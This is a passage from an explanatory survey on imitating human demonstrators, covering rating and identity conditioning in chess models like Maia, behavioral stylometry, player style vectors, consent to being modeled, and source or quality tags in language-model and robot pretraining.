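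Neither number measures whether a whole game looks like one person's. In these tests the model predicts each move from a position the person actually reached, so it never has to continue from its own choice. The example of Tara and Eli shows how little accuracy depends on coherence. The right move is the most likely one for both of them in every position, so a model given the player's identity would make the same predictions as a model without it, and both would be 60% accurate. But if the models sampled their moves, the first would produce Tara's games and Eli's games, while the second would produce games by a player with neither one's profile.

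Allie's games against people also suggest that a policy's accuracy at predicting human moves does not always match players' impressions of whole games. Many opponents enjoyed its humanlike play but repeatedly complained about blunders late in the game, even though its accuracy on human games rose toward the end. The opponents knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected their judgment, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a test in which players don't know. A more direct test of coherence would be to have the policy play complete games and check whether the mistakes in each game cluster as a single person's do.

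### Asking for ratings outside the data

A blended embedding accepts any rating between its endpoints, even one that no player in the data had. Maia-3's training gave equal weight to each 100-point band from 600 to 2600 and to a single band for everyone above 2600. All games above 2600 together therefore had no more weight than those between 1500 and 1600, and the network had to learn the difference between 2700 and 3200 from them.

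Carlson tested the result by raising both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three fixed positions. In two, the predictions changed only slightly. In the third, a middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Three positions are too few to show how common such changes are, but the training data contains too little evidence to justify one that large.

The highest ratings also include many accounts that don't represent human play. In Carlson's unfiltered Lichess data, bots and accounts flagged for cheating or other rule violations supplied 59% to 77% of the moves at ratings of 2900 to 3000, and an even larger share at higher ratings. A policy trained on such data and conditioned on a rating of 3000 would largely imitate chess programs.

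Carlson removed these accounts and gave the model Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. In a smaller experiment, a version trained on the same elite games without the evaluations barely improved on Maia-3, so more examples of strong play weren't enough by themselves. The same method in Go improved predictions for professionals but had no measurable effect for strong amateurs.

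Conditioning on low ratings also causes problems. Maia-2 treats ratings of 600 and 900 the same, because both fall in its lowest category. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a Go player of about 18 to 20 kyu reports routinely beating KataGo's human network when it was set to 10 kyu. Another user suggests that the data contains too few games by weak players. This is one person's experience, but it is what one would expect if the network extrapolates beginners' play from the games of better players.

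Sites usually pair players of similar strength, so some combinations of ratings are rare even when each rating is common. The original Maia trained only on games within one rating band. For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues gave uneven games extra weight in training so that the model would have enough examples of how a player rated 1100 behaves against someone rated 1900.

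## Conditioning on the individual demonstrator

A policy conditioned on a rating of 1500 blends Tara's tactics with Eli's endgames. If it also received the player's name, it could play like either of them. Giving the policy an input that identifies the person to imitate is called identity conditioning. It sets that person's weight in the per-step mixture to 1 and everyone else's to 0.

A team can train a separate network for each person, or train one shared network that takes a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each person as an extra input. ILEED, the method that estimates expertise, also learns numbers for each demonstrator, but uses them to discount poor actions instead of imitating them.

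### Recognizing a player from the moves

Knowing who a player is can add information beyond their rating only if equally skilled people play in recognizably different ways. Behavioral stylometry, which identifies people from their actions alone, tests this. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on 63.7 million Lichess chess games by 16,181 players. The network converts each game into 512 numbers, and training moves the numbers for the same player's games closer together and those for different players' games further apart.

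In the main test, the network compared 100 games by an unknown player with 100 games by each of 2,844 candidates, and picked the right player 98% of the time. Much of this came from memorized openings, since a simple method that used only five opening moves per game was right 93% of the time. When the researchers left out roughly the first 15 moves, the simple method was right 24% of the time and the network 86%. The network recognized players it had never trained on just as well as those it had.

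Skill differences can't explain this result, because the network was right 92.6% of the time when all the candidates were rated close to 1900. Accuracy fell to 54% in a larger pool of 41,184 candidates. Top players are also harder to tell apart, at least for a network trained on amateurs. Among 2,157 high-ranked players, it was right 31% of the time.

### One network per player

The stylometry network can recognize a player but can't choose moves. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains policies that play like particular people. It starts with the Maia 1900 network and continues training a separate copy on each player's games, for 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games. These personal networks matched their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the Maia network for the nearest rating. The table also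 includes players with fewer games.

| Player's games | Nearest Maia | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

A personal network starts to help at about 5,000 games, where it gains only 1.8 points. With 1,000 games it does worse than Maia, probably because it memorizes the few games it has. The gain also appears in positions that were absent from the player's training games, so it doesn't come only from memorized openings.

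Over enough moves, a difference of a few percentage points in prediction accuracy can identify a player. Suppose a player's own network predicts 55% of their moves and another player's network predicts 50%. Over 3,000 moves, the expected totals are 1,650 and 1,500, while chance typically shifts each total by about 27. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 networks on 100 games and picked the most accurate one, they identified the player 98.3% of the time.

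They identified the player correctly 98.9% of the time using only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. So people's mistakes are at least as distinctive as their good moves. In a policy that imitates one person, a habitual mistake can be the most probable move, so lowering the temperature won't remove it.

When the first 15 moves were excluded, the personal networks identified 55% of the 400 players, while the stylometry network identified 95%. Later moves therefore contain individual habits that the personal networks apparently didn't learn to reproduce.

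### Learning a player from 20 games

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it, according to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Their system, Maia4All, needs far fewer games because it borrows from people with long records. It starts from Maia-2, the network that takes ratings as input, and works in three steps:

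1. The team chooses very active players at every rating level as prototypes. It gives each prototype a separate vector in place of the shared one for their rating, then trains the network and the vectors together.
2. A second network learns to recognize which prototype made a set of moves. Given a new player's moves, it finds the most similar prototypes, and a weighted average of their vectors becomes the new player's starting vector.
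3. Further training adjusts only this vector to fit the new player's moves, leaving the network unchanged.

Given about 20 games from each of 110 new players, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of their moves, compared with 51.3% for the nearest Maia and 51.5% for Maia-2. Accuracy was 51.9% without the prototype training in the first step, and 52.5% when Maia4All had that training but started from the vector for the player's rating instead of from similar prototypes. Using 500 games per player instead of 20 added only another 0.4 points.

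With so little data, much of the policy's behavior comes from other people. If Tara's 20 games contain no rook endgames, the policy has to play them much as similar prototypes would. Carlson found a related trade-off when adding player vectors to Maia-3. A new player's vector began to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. Starting from prototypes made the vector useful sooner, but the vector then carried four times as much information about the player's rating, so it separated style from skill less cleanly.

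### Style vectors for chess and Rocket League

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, fitted 47,864 chess players into one network. They added 32 small sets of weights, called adapters, to each of the layers they modified. Player i's version of such a layer has the weights

W_i = W_0 + A_i B_iᵀ, with A_i = Σ α_ij A_j and B_i = Σ α_ij B_j

where W_0 is the shared layer, A_j and B_j make up adapter j, and the sums run over the adapters. Player i's style vector determines the proportions α_ij. The full method does this separately for eight parts of each layer, so a style vector has 256 numbers. Players with similar habits can use the same adapters, so each one's games help to model the others.

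The style vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. The original network received the board but no ratings, so some of this gain comes from information about skill that a rating would also have supplied. Training took about 12 seconds of processor time per player, compared with 20 minutes for a separate network.

The method also works in Rocket League, a soccer game played with cars, which is closer to the video games that policies like VPT learn from. The policy sets eight controls about 25 times a second, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight match. With 100 five-minute games from each of 2,000 players, style vectors raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1% and identified the right player among the 2,000 86.7% of the time.

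Adjusting a player's style vector can also change one trait of their play. Omi and colleagues took chess players whose moves scored high on a trait such as danger to the king, averaged their vectors and subtracted the average of all players. Adding the difference to 2,000 other players' vectors strengthened that trait and had modest effects on other traits. A user could therefore ask the policy to play like a more aggressive version of Tara, even though the data contains no such player.

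### Comparing whole patterns of play

Some newer tests compare a policy's whole pattern of play with one person's, which move-matching accuracy can't do. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) did this for 16 leading players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov. They placed each move on a two-dimensional map according to the board before and after it, divided the map into 225 cells, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's distribution of moves across the cells and the player's.

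| Policy | Moves matched | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a vector for the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

For comparison, the average divergence between two sets of games by the same player was 0.046, and the divergence between the two most similar players was 0.101. Even the best policy was, on average, about as far from its target as those two players were from each other.

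Adding search moved the distribution closer to the player's even though the policy matched far fewer moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the search may favor moves typical of the player, but they caution that it may only smooth the distribution, which could make it look closer to any player's. As in tests of move-matching accuracy, the policies never played a whole game themselves.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested models of individual players on complete games. It modeled eight grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against other opponents, and withheld all 1,609 games they had played against one another. Models of the players then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs. Hanna compared the results and openings with those of the withheld games using total variation distance, the share of games that would have to change for two distributions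 to match.

The comparison model received each player's rating but not their identity, so the difference shows what identity adds. One method replaced the rating input with a vector for the player, which reduced the distance for results from 0.164 to 0.150 and for openings from 0.554 to 0.537. The other used a player vector to re-rank the five most likely moves, which reduced the distance for openings from 0.555 to 0.437 but didn't reduce the distance for results.

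These distances are partly due to small samples, since each pair had only 25 to 131 real games. Hanna estimates that sampling alone would produce a distance of about 0.38 for the openings of the model without identities and 0.32 for those of the re-ranking model. Sampling accounts for roughly half of the apparent improvement in openings.

A further test gives stronger evidence that the vectors capture individuals. Hanna tried all 40,320 possible assignments of the eight identities, and the correct one matched the real openings best. When the same method was applied to game results, the correct assignment ranked only 8,096th. The models therefore reproduced what two people tend to play against each other better than who tends to win. Openings are the most habitual part of chess and so the easiest to reproduce.

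### A person who improves

Suppose Tara missed 60% of knight forks in her first year and 10% in her fifth, and the data contains the same number of forks from each year. A memoryless policy trained on both years misses 35%, which matches neither year. The policy is still a per-step mixture, in this case of her first-year and fifth-year play.

The chess studies mostly avoid this problem. For the personal networks, McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose players whose ratings varied little, and Tang and colleagues trained the prototypes on games from a single year. Carlson fitted each player's vector to earlier games and tested it on later ones, so style carries over to some extent. But those games came from a 12-month period, which is too short to show what happens to style over a decade.

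A team could treat each year of Tara's play as a separate demonstrator, but each vector would then have less data. It could instead use one vector for her style and a separate rating for her skill. A user could then ask for Tara's play at a rating of 1200 or 1800, but only if her style stayed much the same as she improved.

A person can also play in several ways during the same period. In their stylometry study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided individual players' games as White into those that began by moving the king's pawn two squares and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, the two sets of games from one player were as far apart as the games of two different players. Even a model of one person may therefore have to represent several ways of playing.

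### A vector halfway between two people

A shared network can take the average of two people's vectors as input, just as it takes either person's own. When Omi and colleagues trained a single vector on two players' combined games, it closely resembled the average of the players' separate vectors, in both chess and Rocket League. The average vector may therefore produce roughly the mixture that ordinary cloning would learn from those two people.

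In one chess example, the halfway player's scores on traits such as king danger fell between those of the two originals. But a consistently moderate player could have the same average scores as one who attacks like the first player on one move and defends like the second on the next. The halfway vector could therefore cause the same problem as in the park with junctions, where the policy almost never completes either person's route.

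Skill seems to blend more predictably. Omi and colleagues took 100 pairs of players, one weaker and one stronger, and moved the weaker player's vector toward the stronger one's in small steps. The share of games won against the stronger player rose roughly linearly, to about half.

### A person in a situation they never met

In a state that a person never reached, a shared network uses behavior it learned from other people, adjusted by that person's vector. This can work well when the state is new only in its details. The personal chess networks keep their advantage in unfamiliar positions, and the models in Hanna's study partly reproduced games against opponents they had never trained on.

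*Low-dimensional latent spaces*, a preprint on professional players of the shooter game Counter-Strike 2, reports that learned descriptions of individuals stay stable across different environments and roles. (The preprint's method looks for features that don't change between situations, so this doesn't mean that everything about a player carries over.)

Larger changes are harder to test. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses the 1975 world championship match that Fischer forfeited to Karpov. Models of the two players could play it, but there is no real match to compare with the result. Fischer might also have prepared something new for Karpov, which his earlier games wouldn't reveal.

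### Why anonymous video is harder

Chess sites attach an account name to every game, but a collection of web videos may not record who is playing. Channel names are an imperfect substitute, because a channel can feature several players and one person can post on several channels. Many people may also appear too briefly to model. Omi and colleagues' Rocket League collection covered more than 800,000 players, but the vast majority had five games or fewer.

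Stylometry could in principle group anonymous videos by player. However, a network might learn to recognize a channel's screen layout or video quality instead of the person's decisions. Errors in the estimated keypresses could also hide the small differences between players. Petitbois and colleagues gave each recording its own vector, which requires no names but doesn't link recordings of the same person.

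### Consent to being modeled

Linking anonymous recordings to the person who made them also removes that person's anonymity. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that stylometry could connect a chess player's secret account to their public one. Players can make this harder by varying their openings, but that puts the burden on those who want privacy.

A policy that acts like a particular person may be built and used by other people. *Mimetic Models* uses its title term for a model trained on one person's data to simulate that person in new situations. An opponent could practice against the model before a tournament, or an employer could replace a popular tutor with a copy. Chess players already study their opponents' public games, but a model can also predict an opponent's moves in positions that never occurred in those games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore argue that building such a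 model may require the person's consent even when the data is public.

They also point out that a more accurate imitation can do more damage to a person's reputation, because people ignore a crude imitation's mistakes but may attribute a convincing one's to the person it imitates. When people build models of themselves, consent is less of a concern, but others may still need to know whether they are dealing with the person or the model.

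Hanna's study names its eight grandmasters but doesn't discuss consent. Its professional games come from a database whose license lets anyone reuse the records, but that doesn't mean the players agreed to be simulated. Withdrawing consent would also be difficult, because even if a team deleted a player's style vector, anyone with the shared network and about 100 of the player's public games could train a new one.

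## Quality and metadata tags in language-model pretraining

A team that doesn't know who made each recording can still condition the policy on what it does know, such as where the recording came from or how good it looks. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on text. A language model is a policy cloned from writers, with words as the actions. Its web data also mixes people of unequal skill and opposed aims, such as experts and beginners, or honest reviewers and people with something to sell. During pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict this text, it usually gets no information about the source of each document. Developers can add this information by putting a short label, called a tag, before each document.

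### How a tag splits the mixture

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe an untagged model as a mixture over sources. After reading the text x, it predicts the next word y with probability

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, f) p(f | x)

where the sum runs over the possible sources f. This is the formula for the posterior over demonstrators, with websites in place of people. A tag that identifies the source removes the second factor and leaves p(y | x, f).

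Suppose doctors wrote 10% of the pages about a useless remedy and sellers wrote the other 90%. The doctors advise against it 95% of the time and the sellers 5% of the time. A model trained on these pages without tags, and given no other context, advises against the remedy with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. If the model is trained with source tags and given the doctors' tag, the probability is 95%.

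Context can partly replace the tag. For example, a technical opening sentence makes it more likely that the author is a doctor. But as Castillo and colleagues point out, whoever writes the context then controls the inference, and a few sentences of sales talk would make a doctor less likely again.

They also show that a tag lowers the best achievable loss only by the information it adds to the context. Over a whole document, that can't exceed the tag's entropy. A tag with two equally common values therefore lowers an ideal model's total loss by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, over a document of perhaps a thousand words. Any large benefit from tags must come from selecting behavior or from making the text easier to learn.

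### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built an early large language model trained with metadata tags. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, and its 140 gigabytes of training text came from sources such as Wikipedia, books, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums. Every training sequence began with a control code for its source. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene with the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's review with the code for reviews.

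Some of the text came with its web address, which also served as a code. The model learned how addresses relate to the text that follows, so a user could invent an address containing a date and a subject and get a matching article. Comparing how probable a passage is under each code also gives an estimate of which source it most resembles. The evidence for control was mainly sample texts, so it didn't show whether codes make a model more capable.

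### Tagging against filtering

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tagged training text by quality, and these tags play the same role as a requested return. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information such as email addresses, or follow the Python style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker.

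The team compared tagging with filtering, which discarded the documents with the lowest average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Tagging cut the average offensiveness score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. Filtering also worked well, and it beat tagging on Python style. But for personal information and Python style, filtering moved the model's predictions further than any other method did from those of GPT-3 or its code-writing counterpart, which the team used as the standard of general ability. Tagging usually reduced ability only slightly, though filtering did as well or better on programming problems. Two methods that weighted the text by its score did poorly both at reducing unwanted content and at preserving ability.

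The same scorer assigned the markers and graded the output, so some of the improvement may be specific to what that scorer detects. Tagging also didn't make the models safe against an adversary. When another model searched for harmful prompts over ten rounds, the tagged models' replies kept getting more offensive, though they stayed far less offensive than the ordinary model's.

Two details matter for other kinds of data. Markers on single sentences worked much better than markers on whole documents, and introducing markers early in training also helped. On personal information, the model with markers throughout training scored 0.0013, while one that received them only in the second half scored 0.0018 (lower is better).

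*Introspective X Training* (2026) also supports keeping lower-quality text. It compared models trained on text of all quality levels with models trained only on the higher levels. Every model received quality tags, so the comparison isolates the effect of discarding text. The models trained on all levels performed better, and the gap widened with more compute.

A tag can also mark what to avoid. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text. During generation, a search procedure steered away from continuations in which the model predicted the marker. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that starting such measures midway through pretraining was safest for ordinary generation, while starting them at the beginning was safest with the search.

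### Junk data and marked sources

Tags can help even when the sources don't conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of factual information the models stored per parameter. In one experiment, only an eighth of the text was useful. The rest described 100 million other invented people, so many that the models could learn almost nothing about any of them.

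With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same marker, capacity fell only by a factor of two. With 300 exposures and the marker, capacity matched what 100 exposures give without junk, whereas without the marker it was still three times lower. The models apparently learned that text following the marker was worth storing, although the marker itself didn't indicate this.

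The junk biographies and the useful ones described different people, so the marker wasn't needed to separate contradictory answers. It helped the model learn, and a user wouldn't need to request the marked source to get that benefit.

Low-quality web text may do less harm than the junk biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on more loosely filtered web text and found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low quality. A badly written page still contains ordinary language, while the junk biographies contained only random facts. Even in that experiment, junk did no harm when it repeated facts about the same 1,000 people many times.

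### Web addresses and a final phase without tags

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested source tags on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Their method, MeCo, puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict the address. The table shows average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning for models with 1.6 billion parameters. No model received an address during these tests.

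| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No addresses, best 70% of a larger pool | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| No addresses, more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo with addresses replaced by random codes | 160 billion | 56.7 |

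MeCo matched a model trained on 50% more text. Each result comes from one training run, but the gain also appeared with other model sizes and datasets. Random codes worked as well as real web addresses, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source.

The final phase matters because a model that has always received an address has not been trained to predict text without one. Its behavior when the address is missing depends on how the network generalizes, as a policy's behavior does in any state missing from the demonstrations. Training on text without addresses trains the model to imitate the mixture of all sources when no address is given.

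The tags still affected the model's scores after that phase. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Unlike random codes, addresses can also be invented to suit each test. Doing so raised the ten-test average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same addresses made almost no difference to the model trained without tags.

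### When tags weaken inference

A model that receives the source as a tag has less need to infer it. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences with artificial languages. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. Tags revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and half of the training sentences had no tags. The team then gave each model the start of an untagged sentence and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

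| Choices revealed by tags | 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. A probe of their internal activations could identify the grammar no better than chance, although it did better on the untagged model. With longer openings the difference mostly disappeared, and some of the tagged models did slightly better than the untagged one. Higuchi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which tags make it easier to learn how each source behaves but weaken the model's estimate of p(f | x), which it needs when the tag is missing.

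All the models had nearly the same average prediction loss on untagged sentences, so a team that monitored only the loss would miss the problem.

A short history limits a game-playing policy in the way a short opening limits a language model. The history is short at the start of every session, and because VPT's policy uses 6.4-second windows, it often has little more context later. If tags have the same effect on game-playing policies, one trained with detailed tags and run without them could be worse at inferring whom it is imitating than one trained without tags.

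### Which tags help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several tags by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Only full web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them matched the ordinary model's final performance after 60 billion tokens, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. With those examples, its final average was 47.8, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without them, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7, which fits Higuchi and colleagues' finding about short prompts.

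The paper did not reproduce MeCo's gain. Its version of MeCo averaged 46.7, the same as ordinary training, possibly because the data and tests differed from MeCo's. Quality scores and topic labels didn't speed up training either, and adding a quality score to the web address lowered the average to 46.1.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, partly revised this result. The earlier quality score had only three levels, because the scores were whole numbers and the collection had already excluded the worst pages. When the group kept one decimal place, the quality tag also matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens. Combining it with the address brought no further gain.

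Metadata labels can help steer a model without making it learn faster. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, topic and format labels didn't improve training, but giving the model trained with them a suitable label during the test raised its average score from 46.7 to 47.5.

*Beyond URLs* also put some tags after the document, so that the model had to predict them. This sped up training too, though less. Predicting the tags gives the model practice at inferring the source, an ability that tags at the beginning can weaken. The paper didn't test whether this prevents the failures on short prompts.

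### Tags in recent language models

Developers now use source tags in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model trained on text that began with tags for its content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) used tags to keep regional differences that a single model might otherwise blend. Its tagged global model predicted text from every continent better than an untagged one and approached the quality of models trained on text from a single continent.

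Castillo and colleagues tag each segment of about 128 tokens with descriptions of its content, drawn from a set of 844. A separate network processes these tags, and the text can't alter its output. The team also spliced unrelated documents together during training, so that earlier text would be less useful for prediction and the model would rely more on the tags. The model kept following its tags under adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering similar models. When a user supplies no tags, the model predicts its own for the next segment, so it is again inferring from context what kind of text comes next.

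### Robots with quality tags

Robot developers have adopted the same idea. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a 5-billion-parameter robot model on good and poor demonstrations, failures, and attempts by earlier models. They argue that plain training on such a mixture would average different ways of acting. Each episode therefore has tags for its length and its quality, scored from 1 to 5, and people marked the stretches that contain mistakes. Training randomly leaves out some of the tags so the model can work without them. When running the robot, the team can request a fast, high-quality episode without mistakes.

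Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared tags with filtering and weighting. They pretrained three existing robot models on 5,000 simulated demonstrations by crowdsourced operators, then trained each further on 24 new tasks. They measured a demonstration's quality as the share of its time steps that made progress toward the goal. The table shows success rates over 1,200 attempts.

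| Model | Plain cloning | Quality tag for each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

With 1,200 attempts, a success rate near 58% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only SmolVLA's gain is clearly larger than chance variation. For X-VLA, keeping only the better half of the data beat tagging in all four comparisons, so the advantage that tags have over filtering in language models doesn't extend to every robot model. Tagging whole demonstrations did better than tagging ten-frame stretches in five of six comparisons, the reverse of what Korbak and colleagues found for sentences. Ten frames last two thirds of a second, which may be too short to show how well someone is working.

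A quality tag can't reliably select a level of quality that nobody demonstrated. To get beyond that limit, *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) has the robot practice with the highest tag, adds its successful attempts to the data with tags for the quality they achieved, and retrains the policy. Repeating this raises the level of performance that the top tag represents, but it requires a robot that can practice and a way to measure the quality of its attempts.

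### Would tags work on gameplay video?

Online videos come with titles, channel names, dates and view counts. MeCo's success with random codes suggests that channel names could help training even if nobody knows what distinguishes the channels. Channel names would be less useful for steering the policy, because a user would have to find out which channels show skilled play or house building before requesting one.

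View counts are a poor measure of skill. A video can have many views because it is funny, its channel is famous, or it has been online for years, while an expert's silent recording may have few. The quality scores in *Beyond URLs* came from a classifier that imitates a language model's judgments of how educational a page is. A comparable tag for Minecraft would have to rate how well the player plays. A team could check view counts against such a rating, for example by measuring how quickly players in popular and unpopular videos make their first tools.

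Titles are closer to a statement of the goal, but people often write them after the recording. A video called "Diamonds in five minutes" may show a lucky player, so conditioning on that title can select for luck, as conditioning on a high return can. A title also covers the whole video. If the player gathers wood, explores a cave and builds a wall in the same hour, a tag for "building a house" would also select the cave footage.

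Captions fit better because they change during the video. Baker and colleagues conditioned a VPT policy on players' speech, using about 17,000 hours of captioned video. They labeled each stretch of play with the words spoken during it and the lines just before and after. The policy responded to only some requests, perhaps because players often talk about something other than what they are doing. Tags that a model generates from the video of each segment, like the goal labels in AceAction-5M, would avoid that problem but could contain the model's mistakes.

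The picture can also make a tag redundant. A channel's videos often share a logo or a set of colors, and a policy can learn to recognize the channel from these and ignore the tag. The tag might then have little effect in a plain test game without the logo. A possible remedy, based on Castillo and colleagues' splicing, is to include training examples whose earlier frames don't reveal the same information as the tag. Nobody seems to have tried this on gameplay video.

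Even a good tag does not narrow the mixture of demonstrators where it carries no information. If a user supplies no tag, a policy trained partly on untagged video imitates the mixture of everyone who uploaded. Requesting expert play also has little effect in a situation that only beginners recorded, like the ravine in the earlier example.
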